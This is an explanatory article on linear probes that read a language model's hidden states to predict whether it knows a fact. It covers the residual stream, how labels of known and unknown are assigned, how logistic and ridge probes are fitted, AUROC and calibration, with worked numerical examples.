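# Linear probes for what a language model knows, and the meaning of their weight vectors

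## What are hidden states, and what is a linear probe?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. It does this whether or not it learned the answer during training, so a question about an obscure person can produce a fluent but wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

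A linear probe is a small classifier that uses numbers inside the model to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It takes one vector (a list of numbers) that the model computed at one point in the text, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. It can make this prediction before the model produces any of its answer. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) suggest that a developer could use the probe to fetch a document for questions the model would get wrong, have the system decline them, or find gaps to fill with further training.

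### From a question to hidden states

Before a language model processes a question such as "In what city was George Washington born?", from Gottesman and Geva's test set, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model, a type of network called a transformer, then replaces each token with a vector that it learned in training. In most of the models that Gottesman and Geva tested, this vector has between 4,096 and 5,120 entries, and the number of entries stays the same throughout the model.

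The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information from one token's position to another, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the larger one) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

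Here h(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, a(i, ℓ) is the attention update and m(i, ℓ) is the MLP update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer's update stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless a layer in between cancels it. A hidden state, written h for short, is the residual stream at one token after one layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector produces 320 hidden states for a ten-token question, or about 1.3 million numbers. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

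The individual entries of a hidden state need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same output. So there is no reason to expect entry number 1,017 to stand for "city" or "familiar name". Meaning is more likely to lie in directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries, and a linear probe searches for one such direction.

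### How a model recalls a fact

Each question produces hundreds of hidden states, so a researcher has to choose which one to probe. The usual choices rest on an account of factual recall that Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

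Their main method was to block attention. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens ("Beats Music") in a window of neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by up to 60% when the window was in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the remaining words, which state the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops at somewhat earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

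To see what the subject's vector contains by the time the last token draws on it, Geva and colleagues passed the vector through the matrix that normally produces next-token probabilities and looked at the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana" these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". At the subject's last token, the share of such tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Deleting the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, whereas deleting attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was only about 1,000. Attention in the upper layers extracted the answer, and in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the answer as its top-scoring token.

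On this account, when the model processes the Washington question, the early layers add facts about the man to the vector at "Washington". Attention in the middle layers moves this information to the last token of the question, whose vector already contains the request for a birthplace. The upper layers then extract the city.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, ran similar interventions on the newer LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and found the same flow behind correct answers. The flow was much weaker when a model guessed without any strong association to the subject, a difference that a probe could detect. The role of each part varies between models, though. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that recall in Qwen models depends more on attention.

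This account suggests two positions to probe. The first is the last token of the subject, the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. Gottesman and Geva probe there, giving the model only "This document describes George Washington", which names the subject without asking a particular question about it. The second is the last token before the answer, where the model has combined the subject and relation. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) probe there in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. Some studies also read states after the model has answered. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares states at the last prompt token, the last answer token and the token after the answer. Probes at those later positions can show whether a given answer looks wrong, but this is different from showing whether the model had the knowledge to begin with.

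Theory is less useful for choosing the layer, so researchers mostly try them all. Aijaz and colleagues got their best results at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 33 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B and layer 39 of 60 in Gemma-4-31B, though results were similar across a broad range of layers past the middle of the network. Gottesman and Geva average three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up.

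### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from a hidden state h. The weight vector w has one coefficient for each entry of h, and b is a number that shifts the threshold. To train a probe, a researcher collects questions, labels each as known or unknown by checking the model's answers, runs the model once on each question and stores the chosen hidden state. A standard fitting procedure then finds the w and b that best separate the two groups.

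The language model's own parameters do not change while the probe is trained. If they could, a good score might only mean that the model had learned the new task. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it.

Researchers must also test the probe on questions they did not use to fit it. With 4,096 weights and a threshold, a linear classifier can almost always split 4,097 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Aijaz and colleagues took 5,000 facts per model and trained on 4,000 at a time, fewer than the 4,096 entries in a Llama-3.1-8B hidden state. A perfect score on those training facts would have meant nothing, so the result that matters is the score on the 1,000 they held out. How researchers divide the data matters too. Gottesman and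 Geva put different subjects in the training and test sets, so that their probe could not score higher just because a name had appeared in training.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known item scores above a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose a probe gives these scores to five test questions:

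| Question | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | known | 2.1 |
| B | known | 0.9 |
| C | known | 0.3 |
| D | unknown | 0.5 |
| E | unknown | −1.2 |

Three known and two unknown questions make six pairs. The known question scores higher in all but one of them, C against D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies four of the five questions correctly and gets only D wrong. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same, but the probe then classes all five questions as known and its accuracy drops to 60%. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUROC can still have a badly placed threshold or give probabilities that are far too confident.

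### Why the classifier is linear

A deeper classifier would often fit the labels at least as well, but it can learn more of the task itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an earlier language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label, so a probe could only do well by memorising.

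The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the deeper one 92.8%. The extra layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 percentage points, but it added more than 20 points through memorisation on the random labels. The linear probe's score on those labels shows that it can memorise too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends this comparison because a high score may reflect the capacity of the classifier.

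Another reason is that a transformer's attention heads and final output matrix act on the residual stream through linear maps, apart from some rescaling, so later parts of the model could also pick up what a linear probe can. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that any feature the model reads out through a linear map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly readable, and does not establish that "the model knows this" is such a feature.

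There is also a case for complex probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, cites Pimentel and colleagues' argument that the strongest available classifier gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state holds. That is right if the goal is to measure the amount of information, and a linear probe can miss some of it. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The output stage was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right about 20% of the time. A linear probe's failure to find information is therefore only weak evidence that the hidden states lack it.

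### From grammar to knowledge

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio introduced the name "linear classifier probes" a year later, in work on image recognition. In ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers put information about the image in a form that a linear probe can use more easily, but they cannot add to that information, since all their input comes from earlier layers. For several years afterwards, language researchers used probes mainly to study grammar, such as parts of speech, tense and sentence structure.

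Around 2022 researchers turned to truth and knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an output to a language model to estimate the probability that it could answer a given question. They trained it on trivia questions, and their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia it had not seen. But they fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe of a frozen network. The estimate reflected the chance of a right answer, whether the model drew it from memory or from the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

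Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed a frozen model true and false sentences on six topics and trained a classifier on the hidden states, always testing on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Their classifier had three hidden layers, so it was not linear, and it judged existing statements rather than questions the model had yet to answer. Gottesman and Geva's probe a year later was closer to the current form. It applied one weight vector to a frozen model's hidden states, used a fixed function to map the score to the range from 0 to 1, and made its prediction before the model produced any output. By November 2026, Aijaz and colleagues treated the linear version as an established tool and claimed no novelty for it.

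Two common claims about these probes need more evidence than a good AUROC. The first is that the probe detects stored knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an outward boundary, around what a model answers correctly in every phrasing tested, from a parametric boundary, around what its parameters hold and at least one phrasing could bring out. The claim concerns the parametric boundary, but researchers label their training items by the model's answers, and so by the outward one. The second claim is that the weight vector w is the direction of the knowledge boundary, so that moving a hidden state along w would carry it from "unknown" towards "known" as the model itself represents them. A good AUROC shows that the labels correlate with something in the hidden states, but, as Belinkov stresses, a property can be easy to predict from those states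 without affecting what the model does.

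## When does a model count as knowing something?

A linear probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. If a researcher labels a question "known" because the model answered it correctly once, the probe learns to predict one correct answer, which may not amount to knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues note in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that no list exists of what a model really knows, so researchers cannot check the labels against one. They use several kinds of test instead, which often give different results for the same question.

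### Testing the answers to one question

The quickest test is to ask the model a question once and check the answer. Researchers usually use the greedy answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. This answer doesn't vary from run to run, but it can change with the prompt. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S for the capital of Toledo District, the greedy answer was Punta Gorda (correct) after some sets of example questions and Belmopan after others. A test based on a single greedy answer would have classified this fact as known or unknown depending on the examples.

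The alternative is to draw several answers at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. A temperature of 0 gives the greedy answer, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight answers per question at temperature 0.7. They labelled a fact known if at least six answers (75%) were correct, weak if at least two (25%) were, and unknown otherwise.

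They adapted this from SliCK, the method that Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024. SliCK uses ten prompts per question, each with four different worked examples, and takes one greedy answer and sixteen sampled answers from each prompt. The resulting 170 answers place a fact in one of four categories:

- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is correct in all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is correct in some prompts but not all.
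- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never correct, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the answers is correct.

SliCK counts HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts as known, so one correct answer in 170 is enough. Under Aijaz and colleagues' rule, a fact is still unknown if the model answers correctly once in eight tries. Gekhman and colleagues defend SliCK's looser rule by arguing that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. Their categories also predict later accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of other questions, it correctly answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown. When they sorted the questions using fewer than ten prompts, accuracy on the Unknown questions was higher, which suggests that a short test mislabels some known facts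 as Unknown.

### Testing knowledge of an entity

Some probes read only the name of a person or thing, before the model receives a question, so they need a label for the whole entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

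Gottesman and Geva's probe, KEEN, predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly, which avoids the need for a cut-off. Their data covers 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each. Pythia-12B, for example, scored 0.67 on 12 questions about George Washington. A probe trained on these scores can predict that the model knows a fair amount about Washington, but not whether it will get his birthplace right. The scores are also coarse, because a typical entity has only about five questions and a single answer changes its score by about 0.2.

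### Labels that do not depend on the model's answers

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, label questions by how people built them. In one dataset, annotators changed the premise of each question, so that "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise and "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" has a true one. Another dataset contains questions about real entities and questions about invented ones, the latter often written by replacing the name in an existing question.

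These labels are easy to produce and need no grading, but they can overstate or understate what the model knows. A question about a real but obscure person counts as answerable even if the model learned nothing about that person. And a model must have learned who released ChatGPT to reject the Google question, so a false-premise question can be labeled "unknown" even though the model has learned the relevant fact. Recent real entities are another source of unknown items. Ferrando and colleagues checked their results on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, though they concede that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

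A third dataset from Xiao and colleagues translates Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements into seven more languages. Its labels record whether each statement is true, so they are the same for every model. A probe trained on it has to judge a claim it is given, which is easier than recalling the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by testing 13 models on the same facts in two directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% in the direct form but 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from four possible answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier.

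In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues point out another weakness of judging single statements. A classifier might succeed by detecting that the model is uncertain about a claim. A model can have enough information to reject one wrong city without having any idea which city is right.

### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* proposes a stricter test. The researchers collect many plausible answers to one question, score each of them, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the answer is then

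K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K is close to AUROC, but it compares candidate answers to the same question rather than across different questions. A second measure, K*, is 1 if every pair of answers is in the right order and 0 otherwise. In principle K also averages over all phrasings of the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one because they were already sampling 1,000 answers to each question and adding the correct one if it never came up.

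One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, "BMW Group" 0.001, and "Stellantis", "BMW engines" and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two of these six answers are correct, so there are eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. "Volvo" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, K rose to 5/8. K therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the model. A linear probe can also supply the scores, which makes it possible to compare internal and expressed knowledge.

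### One question under every rule

Suppose a real but little-known basketball player was born in Leeds. A model answers "Leeds" in three of eight samples. In version A, the other five answers are all "York". In version B, they are five different cities. The greedy answer is probably "York" in version A and "Leeds" in version B. Suppose also that the model's greedy answer is correct for one of four other questions about the player.

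| Labelling rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | unknown | known |
| Eight samples, cut-offs at 75% and 25% | weak | weak |
| SliCK, if all ten prompts behave alike | WeaklyKnown | HighlyKnown |
| Entity: at least two attributes correct | discarded | known |
| Entity: share of five questions correct | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Real or invented subject | answerable | answerable |
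| True and false statements | "Leeds" true, "York" false | "Leeds" true, other cities false |
| Ranking, scored by how often each answer came up | K = 0 | K = 1 |

The model gives the right answer equally often in both versions, so counting correct samples can't distinguish them. The greedy and ranking rules instead depend on whether any wrong answer is more common than the right one. The labels in the "subject" and "statements" rows would be the same if the model had never answered "Leeds".

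Eight is also a small sample. If the model's true chance of answering "Leeds" is three in eight, a new set of eight answers would give the label "weak" about 83% of the time and "unknown" most of the rest of the time.

### Lucky guesses, aliases and graders

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may correctly guess some attributes of an entity it knows nothing about, and may get the chosen attributes wrong for one it does know. Repeated sampling helps detect some guesses. A model that picks at random among five countries will get at least two of eight answers right about half the time, and so count as weak, but it will get six or more right only about once in 800 attempts. Under SliCK, the same model would almost certainly be right at least once in 160 samples and count as known. Sampling doesn't help when the model makes the same guess every time, for instance because a surname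 sounds French. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in *Inside-Out* by asking only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess.

Names can cause the opposite error, where a correct answer is marked wrong because it uses a name that isn't on the list. In a pilot with 200 English questions, Aijaz and colleagues found 6 known facts when they accepted only the original Arabic-derived answers, and 30 after they added alternative names. But a longer list also makes accidental matches more likely. They had to block matches where the answer already appeared in the question, which it did in 4,070 Arabic questions. Gottesman and Geva accept an answer if any listed name appears in the reply to at least one wording of the question, which raises scores. Answers can also be at the wrong level of detail. When asked for the city where Washington was born, Pythia-12B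 answered "Westmoreland County", which is the right area but not a city.

Aijaz and colleagues checked their text-matching program against language models that judged whether answers had the right meaning. The program and the models disagreed on an estimated 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, depending on the model being tested. Most of these were correct answers that the program had rejected, so some facts labelled unknown should be labelled weak or known. Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and a second grader from another company agreed with it 98.2% of the time. This suggests the grading is consistent, but both graders could still make the same mistakes.

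The label "unknown" can also cover quite different behaviour. Aijaz and colleagues never count a hedged answer as correct, so they give "I don't know" and a confident falsehood the same label. Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts labelled unknown in Arabic and 5.0% of those in English.

### What happens to the middle cases

The weak category is the least stable. When Aijaz and colleagues sampled eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known facts kept their label, but only 59.6% of weak ones did. They used known facts and facts with no correct answer in eight for their probe, leaving out weak facts and those with exactly one correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues likewise dropped entities with a single correct attribute.

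This is reasonable when the aim is to find a direction in the hidden states, because it removes the items whose labels are most likely to be wrong. It also makes the probe look better than it would in use, where nobody can remove the hard questions in advance. The effect on AUROC is easy to work out. If a share p of the items that are not known are weak, then

AUROC(known vs rest) = p × AUROC(known vs weak) + (1 − p) × AUROC(known vs unknown).

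Suppose a probe separates known items from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.95, and known items from weak ones with an AUROC of 0.65. If weak items make up half of the unknown and weak items combined, the probe's AUROC against the combined group is 0.80. The 0.65 is invented because Aijaz and colleagues did not extract hidden states for weak facts and left that comparison to future work.

The middle categories, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown, often contain a large share of the facts. They made up 40% of the data in the 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, and about 38% in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which used 20 prompts per question. These facts also behave differently from those at the extremes. The 2026 study found that ordinary fine-tuning caused much more forgetting of MaybeKnown facts than of HighlyKnown ones, and that training only on HighlyKnown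 facts seemed to make WeaklyKnown ones harder to recall. A probe trained without the middle categories has no examples of where those facts lie in the model's activations.

### Stored, retrievable and correctly answered

"The model knows this" can mean that the model's parameters store the fact, that the model can retrieve it with a particular prompt, or that the model's next answer will be correct. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* uses a parametric boundary for the facts a model stores and an outward boundary for the facts it retrieves with every phrasing tested.

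Calderon and colleagues tested this distinction on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked the model either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts on either task. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction, and the model had to pass all four. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly.

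Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass at least one of two 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. The article's text might also let a model infer an answer it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Letting the models reason before answering gives better evidence that the storage test picks out facts a model can reach with more computation. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded.

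Aijaz and colleagues argue that the facts they label "unknown" are missing from the models, because 91–98% of them never appeared in any of the eight answers. But all eight answers came from one prompt format, so the result can't distinguish facts the models lack from facts they encode but didn't produce with that prompt. The researchers allow for both. Missing facts are plausible for models of this size. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B failed to encode 23% of the Wikipedia facts, and its 1B version failed to encode 85%. The Arabic facts are probably more obscure than those.

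*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks. If so, whether a model stores a fact may not have a single yes-or-no answer, because the model could hold the fact in a form it can use for one kind of question and not another.

For the player from Leeds, three correct answers in eight are some evidence that the model stores the birthplace, or at least something that points towards it. They also show that this prompt retrieves it only some of the time. The chance that the next answer is correct depends on the settings. At the same temperature it is roughly three in eight, while the greedy answer is probably wrong in version A and right in version B. A developer who wants to know when to fetch a document needs labels for whether the next answer will be correct, collected with the prompt and temperature that the finished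 system will use. A researcher who wants to show that a fact is absent from the parameters needs many more prompts, including ones that resemble the training text where the fact would have appeared.

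## How does an inner product classify a new state?

Once a researcher has labelled the questions and stored the hidden states, training a probe takes very little computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on 10,000 stored states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. They used roughly 160 hours of GPU time, mostly to run the language models and collect the states. With a trained probe, classifying a new question takes one pass through the language model, one inner product and one comparison with a threshold.

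### Training a probe, step by step

1. Run the frozen model on every labelled question and store the hidden states from several layers and token positions. Split the questions into training, validation and test sets.
2. Fit a trial probe at each layer and position, and keep the combination that does best on the validation set.
3. Standardise each coordinate of the chosen hidden states, using its average and spread in the training set.
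4. Find the w and b that best separate the known training items from the unknown ones.
5. Choose a threshold on the validation set, according to how costly each kind of mistake is.
6. For a new question, compute w·h + b and compare it with the threshold.

The search for a layer and position can be large. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on models that reason before they answer. They compared seven token positions and chose the last token before the answer, after the reasoning has ended. For Qwen3-14B, they then tried all 40 layers with eleven settings of the penalty described below and chose layer 24, using only validation questions from the TriviaQA dataset. *LUMOS* (2026) likewise picks the layer with the best AUROC on a separate development set.

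If researchers choose the layer on the test set instead, the reported score will be too high, because the best layer's score is partly due to chance. The effect can be small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the best of twelve layers on the test data raised average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The effect may be larger with small test sets. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, report the best layer for each test set of 200 medical statements, so their AUROCs are probably a little high. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the problem by setting aside 10,000 questions only for choosing the layer.

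### Fitting the weights

Most of these studies use logistic regression. It takes the score z = w·h + b, also called the logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive logits give probabilities near 1, and large negative ones give probabilities near 0. Let y_i be 1 if training item i is known and 0 if it is unknown. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that minimise

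L(w, b) = (1/N) Σ [log(1 + e^(z_i)) − y_i z_i] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The part in square brackets equals −log p for a known item and −log(1 − p) for an unknown one. A known item with a probability of 0.82 adds 0.20 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.31 adds 1.17. The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which uses probes to predict events in stories, minimises a version of this loss that also weights the stories. It uses validation data to choose λ from five values between 0.01 and 100. Many papers instead report a setting called C, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty.

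Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever once a probe separates its training items perfectly, because doubling w and b would always lower the first part of the loss. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows how much the strength of the penalty can matter. Its probes use the same classifier for a different task, detecting answers that a supplied document does not support. With the default penalty, a probe on the full hidden state reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its 15,090 training examples but only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set, depending on the model. Tuning the penalty on the training split raised the test AUROC to between 0.886 and 0.900. Keeping the default penalty but first reducing each state to 512 principal components worked almost as well (0.879 to 0.894).

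The penalty also explains why researchers standardise. For each coordinate j of the hidden state, they subtract the training average m_j and divide by the training standard deviation s_j:

x_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j

If one coordinate varies a hundred times as much as another, its weight can be a hundred times smaller and have the same effect on the score, so the penalty would hardly limit that weight. Standardising puts all coordinates on the same scale. Researchers must reuse the training values of m_j and s_j when they process validation and test data, or the same hidden state could receive different scores in different batches.

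Ridge regression is an alternative that treats the labels 0 and 1 as numbers to predict. It minimises

(1/N) Σ (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Ridge regression has an exact solution, which a computer can find by solving a set of linear equations instead of improving w step by step. Aijaz and colleagues fitted their probes this way at every layer. The output can fall below 0 or above 1, so it is not a probability, but a researcher can still rank items by it or compare it with a threshold such as 0.5. Ridge regression also accepts graded labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits it either to right-or-wrong labels or to the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, sorted into bins.

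The simplest method is the difference of means. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the hidden states of the questions a model got right, average those of the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages

They used only the ranking and set no threshold, although zero would be a natural one because it places the boundary halfway between the averages. This method has no penalty to tune and needs few examples. In their tests, 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

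Difference of means and logistic regression generally give different vectors, because the first depends only on the two groups' averages while the second responds to every training item. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates a case where two groups overlap heavily along the line between their averages, yet another linear classifier separates them fairly well. In Mishra and colleagues' medical data, though, the difference of means matched logistic regression.

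More complex classifiers help little when labelled examples are scarce. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per subject area, networks with one or two hidden layers gave much less accurate probabilities than linear probes.

### The geometry of the score

The states where w·h + b = 0 form the decision hyperplane. If h₁ and h₂ both lie on it, then w·h₁ = −b and w·h₂ = −b, so w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0. Any step within the hyperplane is therefore at right angles to w. Changing b moves the hyperplane forwards or backwards along w without tilting it. The signed distance from the hyperplane to a state h is

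d(h) = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

The score is positive on the "known" side of the boundary and negative on the "unknown" side. To get the state's distance from the boundary, we divide the score by the length of w, because the raw score depends on that length as well as on where the state lies.

Take a hidden state with only three coordinates, and suppose training gave w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. The length of w is √(4 + 1 + 0) ≈ 2.24. For two new states:

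| | State A: (1.5, 0.5, 7) | State B: (0.4, 0.6, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit w·h + b | 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.8 − 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 |
| Probability of "known" | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Signed distance | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Class at a threshold of 0.5 | known | unknown |

The third coordinate has no effect on the logit because its weight is zero. Changing it from 7 to 700 would move the state a long way, but parallel to the hyperplane. The nearest point on the hyperplane to state A is (0.9, 0.8, 7), where the logit is 1.8 − 0.8 − 1 = 0. If b were 0 instead of −1, both logits would rise by 1, and the probe would classify state B as "known" with a probability of 0.55.

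Doubling both w and b leaves the hyperplane and the distances unchanged, but the logits become 3 and −1.6, and the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.17. The direction of w and the ratio of b to the length of w determine which side of the hyperplane a state is on. The length of w determines how quickly the probability changes with distance. A stronger penalty usually makes w shorter, which moves the probabilities towards 0.5.

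### Scoring raw states with one vector

If a researcher standardised the training states, new states need the same treatment. This doesn't require a separate step at run time, because the division and subtraction fold into the weights:

w·x + b = Σ w_j (h_j − m_j)/s_j + b = Σ (w_j/s_j) h_j + (b − Σ w_j m_j/s_j)

So the weights for raw states are w_j/s_j, and the new offset is b − Σ w_j m_j/s_j. Suppose the example's w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1 were fitted to standardised states, and the raw coordinates had averages (1, 2, 5) and standard deviations (0.5, 2, 1). The equivalent raw weights are (4, −0.5, 0), and the offset is −4. The raw state (1.75, 3, 12) standardises to (1.5, 0.5, 7), which is state A. The folded probe gives the raw state a logit of 7 − 1.5 − 4 = 1.5, the same as the original probe gives state A.

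However, the two vectors point in different directions. The first weight is twice the size of the second in the standardised version and eight times the size in the raw version. The distances differ too (0.67 and 0.37 for state A), though both versions rank the states in the same order. Anyone who wants to interpret w, or add it to the hidden states, has to know which version it is.

Rathmayr and colleagues fold their reduction to 512 components into the same vector. Scoring then takes under half a millisecond, while the language model takes 60 to 198 milliseconds to process the text.

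### Ranking, calibration and decisions

A probe's probabilities are calibrated if, among the items that receive about 0.7, about 70% are in fact known or correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the items into bins by probability, often ten of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |average probability in the bin − share correct in the bin|

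Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to 60% of items, of which 75% are correct, and 0.2 to the other 40%, of which 20% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.09.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared a linear probe on a small Gemma model with seven other ways of judging whether an answer was correct. Nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer, so the questions tested reading more than stored knowledge. The probe had the best AUROC, about 0.88, but an ECE of 0.22. Confidence scores generated by the model itself had an ECE of only 0.07, but ranked the answers almost at random. A rule that gives every answer the average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but can't help choose between answers.

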